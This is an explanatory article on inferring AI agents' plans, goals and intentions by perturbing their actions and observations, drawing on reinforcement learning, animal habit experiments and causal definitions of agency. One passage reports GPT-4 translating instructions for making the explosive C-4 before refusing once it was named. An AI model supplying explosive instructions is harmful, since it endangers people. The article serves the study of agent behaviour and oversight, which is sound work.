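# Inferring an agent's plans and goals by disturbing its actions and observations

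## The agent's interface and the ways to disturb it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Examples include a chess program and a language model that can operate a web browser. Experimenters can study how an agent makes decisions by making it wait, removing an option or hiding part of its view, then comparing its behavior with what it did before. From the difference, they infer whether the agent plans, how far ahead it plans, and what its goals are. The method does not require access to the agent's internal workings, so it also applies to systems that experimenters cannot inspect.

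### The loop between agent and environment

A robot is in a room of square cells. A key lies on the far side of a wall, eight moves away through the wall's only doorway or twelve moves away around the wall. At each step, the robot receives a picture of the room and chooses to go north, south, east or west. It then moves to the neighbouring cell, or stays put if a wall is in the way. This repeats until the robot reaches the key.

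The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, it has these parts:

- The state s is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: the robot's cell, the key's cell, the walls.
- The action a is one of the four moves.
- The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
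- The reward f(s,a) is a number attached to taking a in s. Here it is 1 for the move that reaches the key and 0 for every other move.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected sum f(s₀,a₀) + γf(s₁,a₁) + γ²f(s₂,a₂) + … for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. A robot that walks straight to the key collects its reward on the eighth move, so the value of the start is γ⁷. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward, adjusting its policy to raise this value. The trained agent may pursue the reward its designers wrote down, or something that merely went along with that reward in training.

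The agent often sees only part of the state. If a robot's camera shows only the cells ahead, two doorways may look the same, and the robot has to remember how it got there to tell them apart. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gives the agent an internal state z, which it updates after each action and observation and uses to pick the next action. This z matters for the experiments because some disturbances change only z and leave the world unchanged.

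*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines the interface between agent and environment as two finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, each with at least two members. It defines an agent as any function from the history so far to probabilities over the next action. The agent and environment take strict turns, so the definition doesn't include when an action takes effect. That timing matters in tests of planning, so the *action interface* here has three components: the actions open to the agent, when they take effect, and the observations that come back. An *interface perturbation* is a deliberate change to the interface made without altering the agent's parameters, the numbers set by training.

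### What experimenters can change

The simplest thing to change is the time before acting. The experimenter holds the robot in its starting cell for five steps, shows it the same picture each time and discards the move it picks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call these *thinking steps* in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (a box-pushing puzzle). Nothing in the world changes during the pause, so if the robot reliably behaves differently afterwards, the cause must lie in z, which kept updating. A robot without memory, whose choice depends only on the current picture, has the same action probabilities after five thinking steps as after none.

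Experimenters can also replace the action the robot chooses with a different one. One version, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) applied to video-game players, is called sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018) defines it as the environment repeating the agent's previous action, with some fixed probability, instead of executing the one it has just selected. For example, a robot that has been moving east chooses north at the doorway but moves east again. If it was following a memorised sequence of moves without using its observations (*open-loop behaviour*), it is now one cell off, and the remaining moves no longer suit its position.

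Forbidding an action is a close relative of replacing it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, separate the policy π from the probabilities of the actions that actually take effect. If only some actions are permitted in state s, the executed probabilities are

P(a|π,s) = π(a|s) / Z for a permitted action, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the sum of π(a|s) over the permitted actions. Suppose the robot goes east with probability 0.7, north with 0.2, and south or west with 0.05 each. Forbid east, and Z is 0.3, so north rises to two thirds. The robot now mostly goes north, yet it has not responded to anything: π is the same as before, and the arithmetic has moved the probability. Evidence about planning has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a change in its choices several cells before the forbidden move. The same framework covers a human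 who overrides the agent and a motor that has worn out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how the override works. It makes a difference, then, whether the agent has had any chance to find out.

Observations can be delayed or withheld. With a delay of three steps, a robot sees the room as it was three moves ago. A robot that keeps track of its own moves can work out where it is now, while one that only reacts to what it sees turns too late. If an agent carries on without observations, that does not settle whether it plans, since a fixed sequence of moves may itself be the product of planning. An example that Murphy uses suggests a sharper test. An agent makes two moves. Going down first guarantees a reward of 20. Going up first leads by chance to one of two states, and the second move that gives 30 in one state gives nothing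 in the other. An agent that can observe the state before its second move should go up, since it can then get 30 every time. If it must commit to both moves in advance, going up gives only 15 on average, so it should go down. An agent that plans, and knows it will lose its observations after the first move, should therefore change its first move while it can still see.

An experimenter can take a tool away from an agent in two ways. If the tool is a robot's gripper, the experimenter can delete "grab" from the robot's list of actions, or leave "grab" on the list and disable the gripper. The second way removes an *affordance*, something the agent can do in its situation. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson; water, for example, affords swimming to a fish. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines the term formally. It gives each action an intent, which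 is a desired distribution over next states, and counts a state and an action as an affordance when the actual distribution is within a distance ε of the intended one. A robot beside the west wall can choose "west" but won't move west, so moving west is not an affordance there. Tests on language-model agents, which call on tools such as a search engine or a calculator, use both methods. Disabling a listed tool without telling the agent also shows whether the agent notices.

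Finally, the experimenter can keep every action but change its effects. For example, the door might now lock behind the robot, or a tile near the key might send it back to the start. In the notation, this is a change to T. The change is strictly in the environment rather than at the interface, and the agent learns of it only through what it observes or what somebody tells it. The difference between changing an action's effects and replacing the action is partly a matter of how we describe it. A rule that turns "east" into "north" in a certain cell has the same effect as a floor that deflects the robot northward there.

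### Whether, how far, and toward what

Taufeeque and colleagues call a sequence of future actions a plan, and they reserve *search* for a process that generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. Good behaviour in familiar conditions does not show that an agent has a plan or searches for one. Murphy distinguishes planning at decision time, when the agent works through possible futures before each move, from background planning, in which simulated experience trains a policy that afterwards only reacts. Two robots built in these two ways may take the same path to the key. If an experimenter then blocks the doorway in plain view, the robot that searches takes the long way round at once, while the robot that reacts may keep bumping into the obstacle. But if the reactive robot's training included thousands of rooms with blocked doorways, it will turn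 aside just as promptly. How strongly a detour suggests search therefore depends on what the training covered.

How far ahead does it plan? The answer turns on what "far" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses.

In these tests, an agent's *goal* is the outcome or reward that explains its choices across changes to its environment, such as moving the key. Behaviour in a single setting fits too many possible goals. If the key was in the north-east corner of every training room, "go to the key" and "go to the corner" predict the same moves there, but they predict different moves when the key is elsewhere. Cao and colleagues note that a reward that is constant everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is compatible with any behaviour, and that only the specific reward allows valid predictions in a changed environment. An agent can also plan far ahead towards the wrong goal,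 as when the robot plans all eight moves to an empty corner.

### Three meanings of "planning horizon"

Suppose a coin worth 0.5 lies two moves from the robot's start, in the opposite direction from the key, and the episode ends when the robot picks up either. At γ = 0.95, the key is worth 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and the coin 0.475. At γ = 0.8, the key is worth about 0.21 and the coin 0.40. The key is worth more than the coin when γ is above about 0.89, and less when γ is below it.

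In this sense, the horizon depends on *discounting*, or how quickly later rewards lose their weight. Murphy interprets 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives an expected lifetime of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 5 steps for γ = 0.8. If each step takes a tenth of a second, 20 steps last two seconds. Discounting has no sharp cutoff, so a reward thirty steps away still counts a little.

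*Search depth* is the number of steps that an agent simulates before it chooses. In full forward search, which Murphy describes, the agent considers every action and every possible next state down to depth d, so the computation required grows exponentially with d. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) observes that a fixed depth tends to make the agent greedy. A robot that searches five moves ahead finds the coin but not the key, whatever its discount factor. But such programs usually estimate the future value of the states where the search stops, and with a good estimate, even a search of depth one sends the robot to the key.

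The *reach of a represented plan* is the number of future actions that the agent's internal state encodes at a given moment. It is a property of the agent's internal mechanism, and researchers measure it by looking inside the network.

In practice, the first two senses are often treated as one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats the discount factor γ and the planning horizon as interchangeable, and notes that tree-search programs commonly set their depth to 1/(1 − γ). This is harmless for someone who is building a planner and knows which parameter they are setting, but it can mislead someone trying to infer the parameter from behaviour. A robot that takes the coin may discount steeply, or it may value the key highly but search only five moves deep. A robot that goes for the key may not search at all, if background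 planning at γ = 0.95 has shaped its reactions.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the horizon over which a task scores the agent from the horizon over which the agent plans. They prove that when the agent has estimated its model of the world from little data, a shorter planning horizon can give better results because it guards against overfitting. An agent may therefore make short-sighted choices because its model is poor, even if it cares about the future. They also show that at γ = 0, barring ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities. Such an agent will not react if an experimenter changes only the later consequences of its actions, however well it understands the change.

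### Testing a finished agent and retraining it

An experimenter can disturb an agent after training, with its parameters frozen, or train it again with the disturbance in place. The first approach tests the agent as training left it. The agent may still adapt during the test, through its memory or, for a language model, through the text in its context, but only if it already had the ability to do so.

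The drawback is *distribution shift*, the difference between training and test conditions. A robot that has never seen a black image may freeze when its camera goes dark, even though it was planning well a moment earlier. Failure under an unfamiliar disturbance is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's planning than success is.

Retraining removes the strangeness and asks what the agent can learn, and here the learning algorithm has a say. Suppose an overseer turns the robot back at the doorway nine times out of ten, and each refusal costs two moves. The doorway route now takes 26 moves on average, against 12 for the way round. Langlois and Everitt prove that algorithms which simply maximise total reward, such as evolution strategies, aim at the best policy for the world with the overseer in it; the robot learns to go round. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, instead estimates a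 value for each state and action that satisfies

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The overseer's rule appears nowhere in this equation. In the version that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the robot ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, and it keeps trying the doorway. Both robots trained on the same reward in the same room. Somebody who saw only their behaviour might call one of them short-sighted, when the difference lies in how they learned.

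### Reading and editing activations

The main alternative to disturbing the interface is to study the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it computes. An *internal probe* is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from the activations, such as the direction in which the robot will later leave a given cell. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an *activation intervention*, in which they edit the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For a linear probe with weights p and activations h, Taufeeque and colleagues add p(α − p·h)/‖p‖² to h whenever the reading p·h is below a chosen level α, which is the smallest edit that raises the reading to α. If the edited reading stands for "north" and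 the robot, in the same room with the same picture, goes north where it would have gone east, then the network was using the information the probe read.

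## Experiments on animals and people that set the pattern

Biologists and psychologists developed most of these disturbances in experiments on animals and people. They could not read a plan from a goose's brain, for example, so they interfered with what the goose was doing.

### Routines interrupted halfway

When an egg rolls out of her nest, a greylag goose stretches her neck over it and pulls it back with the underside of her beak. She also moves her beak from side to side to stop the egg from rolling off course. In experiments published in 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away during this movement. The goose still finished pulling her head back, but the side-to-side steering stopped. The steering therefore depended on feeling the egg, while the pull, once begun, was open-loop, meaning it continued without feedback from the egg.

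That conclusion holds only for a single stroke of the neck. *Konrad Lorenz*, a page of an online psychology textbook, quotes Bermant and Alcock (1973), who report that when the egg slips away, the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside and starts again. So she does check the result between strokes. Finishing the movement without the egg also doesn't show that she had no goal, since a golfer whose ball disappeared in mid-swing would finish the swing too.

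Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* famous in cognitive science as a case of mindless routine that looks like thought. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow. She brings it back to the threshold and goes in again, and she does this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

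*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the test in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the wasp repeated its routine each time until he lost patience and stopped. But he also tried another colony, where the wasps dropped the routine after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later saw a related wasp do the same on her fifth attempt. A popular biology book of 1931 reported Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who probably took the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result, and Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge.

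The largest trial Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, and ten broke the routine by drawing the prey in. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The twelve, like Fabre's wasp, were still repeating the routine when the experimenter stopped, so nobody knows how long they would have continued.

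The repeated visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner, who tested other digger wasps in 1959, pointed out that some of them use the trip inside to turn round, which they must do before dragging the prey in. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going back in helps keep the prey from jamming in the tunnel. If the visit serves a purpose other than inspection, repeating it is no evidence that the wasp lacks a goal. The story relies on the assumption that a second visit is pointless because she has only just looked.

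### Spoiling the reward, or giving it away

Outcome devaluation changes the value of a learned action's outcome without changing the action itself. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one food repellent by pairing it with illness. This was the food earned by pressing for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When both groups could press the lever again, but without receiving food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

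No food came during the test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something nasty. The control rats had also been ill, so illness in general could not explain the difference, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that this food is bad. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. A rat pressing from habit would have only a stored tendency to press, built up while the food was good, and the aversion training would not have changed it.

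With long training, rats can become insensitive to devaluation, which researchers usually interpret as a habit taking over. Dickinson, in *Actions and habits* (1985), argued that this happens because a well-practised animal no longer experiences its rewards rising and falling with its efforts, not because of the amount of training itself. A schedule that weakens the correlation between effort and reward from the start favours habits after little training. The same lever press can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

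A subject whose behaviour does not change after devaluation may not know, or not accept, what the experimenter has changed. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained volunteers for six sessions to respond to coloured buildings, each of which led to pictures of either faces or landscapes. The volunteers' knowledge of which building led to which pictures fell from 93% correct to 79% over the training, and those who knew less tended to look more habitual when the experimenters declared one kind of picture worthless. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. Insensitivity to devaluation therefore has several possible causes, but sensitivity is good evidence that the subject represents the outcome. Rafei and colleagues also note that experiments in people and rodents have repeatedly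 failed to show that more training produces more habit.

In contingency degradation, the reward keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. The usual measure of dependence is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action).

If a press brings juice with probability 0.3 and waiting brings nothing, ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.3. If waiting also brings juice with probability 0.3, ΔP is zero, although each press is as likely to bring juice as before. There is no obvious reason for this to weaken a habit built up by past rewards, but an animal that presses in order to get juice no longer has a reason to press. The marmosets in *Controlling one's world* learned two actions, each for a different juice. The experimenters then gave free juice, and counted the animals as goal-directed if they performed an action less when the free juice was the one it produced than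 when it was the other one. They compared the two juices because free juice of any kind might make a marmoset less thirsty or distract it.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, reversed the dependence of reward on action. University students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key about once a second. In training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. In the test, the probability for a press stayed the same but waiting earned coins with probability 0.9, so ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3. Over a two-minute block, pressing constantly would earn about 72 rewards and never pressing about 108. In the first experiment, fifty students had practised with one shape for 24 blocks and another for only 6. They cut their pressing from about 0.9 per second to 0.38 for the more practised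 shape and 0.36 for the less practised one, and the evidence favoured no difference by seven to one. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice. Three days of practice may be too little to build a habit of this kind, or people may have the habit and override it.

### Races against a deadline

If people prepare a habitual response and then replace it before they move, ordinary tests will not detect the habitual response. Psychologists already had a method, the stop-signal task, for timing a process that produces no visible movement. Participants press a key as fast as they can when a go signal appears. On a minority of trials, a tone soon follows as the signal to withhold the press. When they succeed, there is no reaction time to record.

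Gordon Logan and William Cowan showed in 1984 how to estimate the time a person takes to cancel a planned press. Their model is a race between a "go" process, which ends in a press, and a "stop" process, which starts at the tone and cancels the press if it finishes first. The model assumes that the tone doesn't change the speed of the go process, so researchers can use trials without a tone to estimate how fast that process would have been on trials with one.

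Suppose ten such trials give reaction times of 380, 410, 430, 450, 470, 490, 510, 540, 580 and 640 milliseconds. When the tone comes 250 ms after the go signal, the participant fails to stop on 40% of trials. In the model, these are the 40% of trials with the fastest go process, so the stop process must finish just after the fourth-fastest time, 450 ms. Subtracting the 250 ms before the tone gives a stopping time of about 200 ms.

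The estimate can be checked against two predictions. If the tone comes at 300 ms instead, the stop process should finish at about 500 ms, after six of the ten presses have occurred, so the participant should fail to stop on 60% of trials. With the tone at 250 ms, failed stops should average about 418 ms, compared with 490 ms for all ten presses. If the tone also slows the go process, fewer presses occur before the stop process finishes, and the method underestimates how long stopping takes.

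Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, looked for hidden habits by fixing when people had to respond. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for four days, 4,000 trials in all. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two symbols. With unlimited time to respond, participants mastered the new rule in about 44 trials, compared with about 40 for a set of symbols they had barely practised, so by this measure the four days of practice had produced no habit.

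Next, the participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the last one. The symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1,200 ms before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare each response. With less than about 300 ms, people guessed. Between 300 and 600 ms, they often pressed the key that had been correct before the swap, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. In the 300 ms after people first became able to respond to the symbols, the old response was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

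Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with another race. The old response becomes ready at one time after the symbol appears, and the new response becomes ready later and replaces it. The person makes whichever response is ready when they move. If the old response is ready at 400 ms and the new one at 550 ms, a press at 450 ms will be the old response, while a press at 700 ms will be the new one, even though the habit is still there. A second group practised for twenty days and made more of these errors under pressure. The model can explain this without assuming a stronger habit, as long as the group prepared the old response sooner. If the old response is ready at 350 ms instead of 400 ms, the window in which it can appear grows from 150 to 200 ms, even though the new response is still ready at 550 ms.

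A short deadline exposes habits better in some tasks than in others. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups the same six sessions of training and then tested both with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. One group had to swap responses. Its rate of old responses was 28 percentage points lower at the longest preparation times than at the shortest, as the race model predicts. The other group had to withhold responses that led to a devalued picture, and even at the shortest times it withheld 83% of them. It also withheld about a fifth of the responses it should have made. After a correction for this general reluctance to press, habitual responding declined only slightly with more time. Rafei and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether to press at all, so a tendency not to press under time pressure can hide the habit.

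### Habits that pass for plans

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to separate planning from habit in every trial, without a special test at the end. The participant first chooses A or B. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, A leads to second stage *a* 70% of the time and to *b* 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. At the second stage, the participant makes another choice, which may or may not win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly.

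The informative trials are those on which a choice leads to the unusual place and still pays. Suppose both second stages start with an estimated value of 0.5. The participant chooses A, lands in *b* and wins, which raises the estimate for *b* to 0.75. A planner, or *model-based* learner, works out each choice's value from where it leads:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

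After a rare transition, the planner switches to B, even though choosing A has just led to a reward. A simple *model-free* learner, which stores a value for each choice and adjusts it based on results, raises the value of A and chooses it again. Over many trials, a planner can be identified because a reward makes it repeat its choice after a usual transition but switch after a rare one. The model-free learner repeats a rewarded choice after either kind of transition.

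Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, tested this reasoning on simulated agents whose methods they knew. They first found that planning gave almost no advantage in the original task, where the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple learner on 55.8%. Animals tend to drop a demanding strategy that brings no advantage, so researchers who wanted to use the task with animals had a reason to make it more predictable. Akam and colleagues built a version with no second choice, in which each first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time. One second stage gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every fifty trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

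But in this version the simple learner also showed the planner's signature, even though its rule for updating values ignored transitions. This happened because the learner tended to choose correctly when it already had a strong preference before the trial, and a correct choice was more likely to lead to a usual transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. Those outcomes were therefore disproportionately common when the learner was going to repeat its choice anyway. Adding a term to the analysis for whether each choice had been correct removed the false signal.

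That correction does not rule out a more sophisticated habit. Consider an agent with four fixed rules: after a reward in *a*, choose A; after a reward in *b*, choose B; after no reward in *a*, choose B; after no reward in *b*, choose A. If it chooses A, reaches *b* and is rewarded, it switches to B, just as the planner does. It can learn these rules by trial and error, without ever predicting where a choice will lead. It can still be distinguished from a planner because its choice depends only on the previous trial, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier ones.

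Another of their agents escapes this check too. It tracks which second stage is currently better, and always chooses A when that is *a* and B when it is *b*. It won about as often as the planner, and past trials influenced its later choices in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by comparing how well each model fitted the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. People usually do about 200 trials, and experimenters explain the transitions to them beforehand. For those reasons, Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits account for most of the published human results. They worry more about animals, which practise long enough to discover the regularity.

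They proposed occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports a task built this way. A reward in *b* no longer determines the next choice, because the route to *b* may have changed. A planner that tracks the transitions can adjust. A fixed set of responses would need a separate entry for each combination of reward locations and current transitions, which makes it much harder to learn, though still possible in principle.

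## A formal test for having a goal or an intention

Reversing the transitions in the two-step task changes where each choice leads, and a planner changes its choices in response. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent by this kind of response, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, will set a new price when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is not an agent, even though it stops the water very well, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

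### Graphs that include the rules

The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it was heading for, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

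0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, 0.30.

In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, the mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. The graph would look the same for a wind-up toy that always turns right.

A *mechanised causal graph* gives each variable a second variable, its mechanism, representing the rule that sets it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, p. The mechanism of U is the cheese's usual location, q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed such graphs in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) for games with several players, where the best rule for one player depends on the rules the others follow. Arrows between mechanisms distinguish the mouse from the toy. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, heading left becomes the better choice, and the mouse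 changes its policy if it learns of the change, so its graph has an arrow from U's mechanism to D's. The toy keeps turning right, so its graph has no such arrow.

Changing a mechanism is different from changing a variable once. An experimenter who lifts the mouse onto the left square in a single run changes X but not the ice, and a mouse that learns only from earlier runs cannot adapt in time. To change the mechanism, the experimenter alters the ice for every run and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle.

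To find the arrows, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and sees whether the mouse's policy responds. If the ice changed to p = 0.25 just as the cheese moved to q = 0.1, heading right would still succeed 70% of the time, and the mouse would seem to ignore both changes. Tested separately, the ice and the cheese each alter its policy. That does not yet show which of them the mouse cares about, so the experimenter asks two more questions about each arrow:

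- **Does the policy still respond when the variable no longer affects anything else?** Suppose the cheese now arrives with the same probability wherever the mouse stands. The mouse has no more reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese affects nothing further in the graph, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the policy still responds to its location.
- **Does the response stop when the agent's own choice no longer affects anything?** Suppose the mouse slides at random, whichever way it heads. It now has no reason to adjust to the cheese's location. Its earlier adjustments were therefore for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

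An arrow is *terminal* if the answer to both questions is yes. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something the agent wants for its own sake to the mechanism of one of its decisions. Here the only one runs from the cheese to the mouse's choice.

A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 19 degrees. If the experimenter replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room, which makes the room colder. Its rule does not respond to what the switch does, so the graph has no terminal arrow and the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. It treats reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different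 environment, while a finished policy with frozen parameters generally would not adapt.

The paper includes a proof that, under strong assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct graph. The agent has to respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter has to be able to impose any rule on any variable. The procedure identifies two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter included. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position affects nothing else in the graph, its arrow becomes terminal, and the mouse appears to want to stand on the right-hand square for its own sake.

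### Intended effects and side effects

A goal may explain many choices, whereas an intention belongs to a particular one. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention in causal models in 2018, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it. In the 2018 version, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it chose its policy to influence the outcome variable and the outcome is the best one possible under that policy.

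Ward and colleagues object to the 2018 definition using the example of a recommender system that gains whenever its user keeps watching. The system does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Under the definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep, so it does not intend the watching that its recommendations cause.

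Their replacement starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for it, provided that the other action was also certain to produce that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 60, and he would pay 5 to spare the car. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

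| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 35 | 0 |
| Insurance pays out either way | 35 | 100 |
| Car is destroyed either way | 35 | −5 |

Bob intended to get the insurance money, because he would rather keep his garage if the insurance paid out regardless. He foresaw that the fire would destroy the car, but that was a side effect, because he would still prefer to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

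People often act for several reasons, and then the comparison needs refining. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 8. She gets three benefits worth 6 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. She also gets a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Donating is worth 18 − 8 = 10. If her friends would be impressed anyway, not donating is worth only 6, so she still donates, and the simple comparison wrongly makes impressing them a side effect. But if any two of the benefits were certain, not donating would be worth 12. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes Y that is just large enough to make an alternative policy π′ as good as the actual policy π:

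E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π].

The left side is the agent's expected utility as things are. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. Alice intends all three benefits, because each belongs to a pair that satisfies the inequality and neither member of the pair does so alone. She does not intend the newsletter, because it never helps to satisfy the inequality. So if an experimenter guarantees one outcome and the agent's behaviour does not change, this shows only that the outcome was not a sufficient reason by itself.

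The definition so far depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an experimenter usually cannot see. Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent chooses differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every intervention and prefers its actual policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

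The behavioural version of the test was tried on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replied that they should call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

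The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and refused because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. The name may instead have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. An experimenter could check this by naming the explosive in both versions of the request and changing only whether the user already knows how to make it.

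### Actions the agent did not choose

In the test for intention, the experimenter fixes an outcome and lets the agent choose its action. If the experimenter fixes the action instead, the action is no longer evidence of what the agent wants. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) works out the consequences for software that infers a person's plan and sometimes carries out a step for them.

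An operator may be following plan p, plan q or both. Plan p is to do a, then b, then c, and plan q is to do a, then d. After seeing the operator do a, the observer considers "only p", "only q" and "both" equally likely. The operator follows each plan in two of the three cases, so each plan has a probability of 2/3.

If the operator does b next, she must be following p. The probability of q falls to 1/3, because an operator with both plans would have done b only half the time, and one with only p would have done it every time. But if the software does b for her, the probability of p stays at 2/3, because the software's action does not depend on her plans. To calculate this, the observer removes the causal link from plan to action, following a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for interventions.

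The forced action still affects what she can do next, and her next action provides the evidence. Once someone has done b, an operator following p can do c. If she does c herself, the observer can be certain of p. If she does d, the probability of p drops to 1/3. Likewise, an experimenter who forces a robot through a doorway learns nothing about its goal from its going through, but may learn something from what it does on the other side.

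Forced actions are useful for learning about the actions themselves. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that gives an agent sequences of instructions to carry out in a simulator. The program uses the results to work out what each action requires and what it changes. For example, an observer who has only seen a delivery robot carry blue crates might conclude that crates have to be blue. The program can find out that colour makes no difference by setting up a situation with a crate of another colour and ordering a delivery. The results describe what the robot can do, but they are not evidence of what it wants, because it did not choose the deliveries.

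### What an agent must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study decisions that affect an agent's reward but not its environment, such as a bet or a diagnosis. They prove that, for almost all such decision problems, if an agent adapts well to many changes in its environment, its choices determine a causal model of that environment. Someone tells the agent how the environment has changed, and it chooses without further training.

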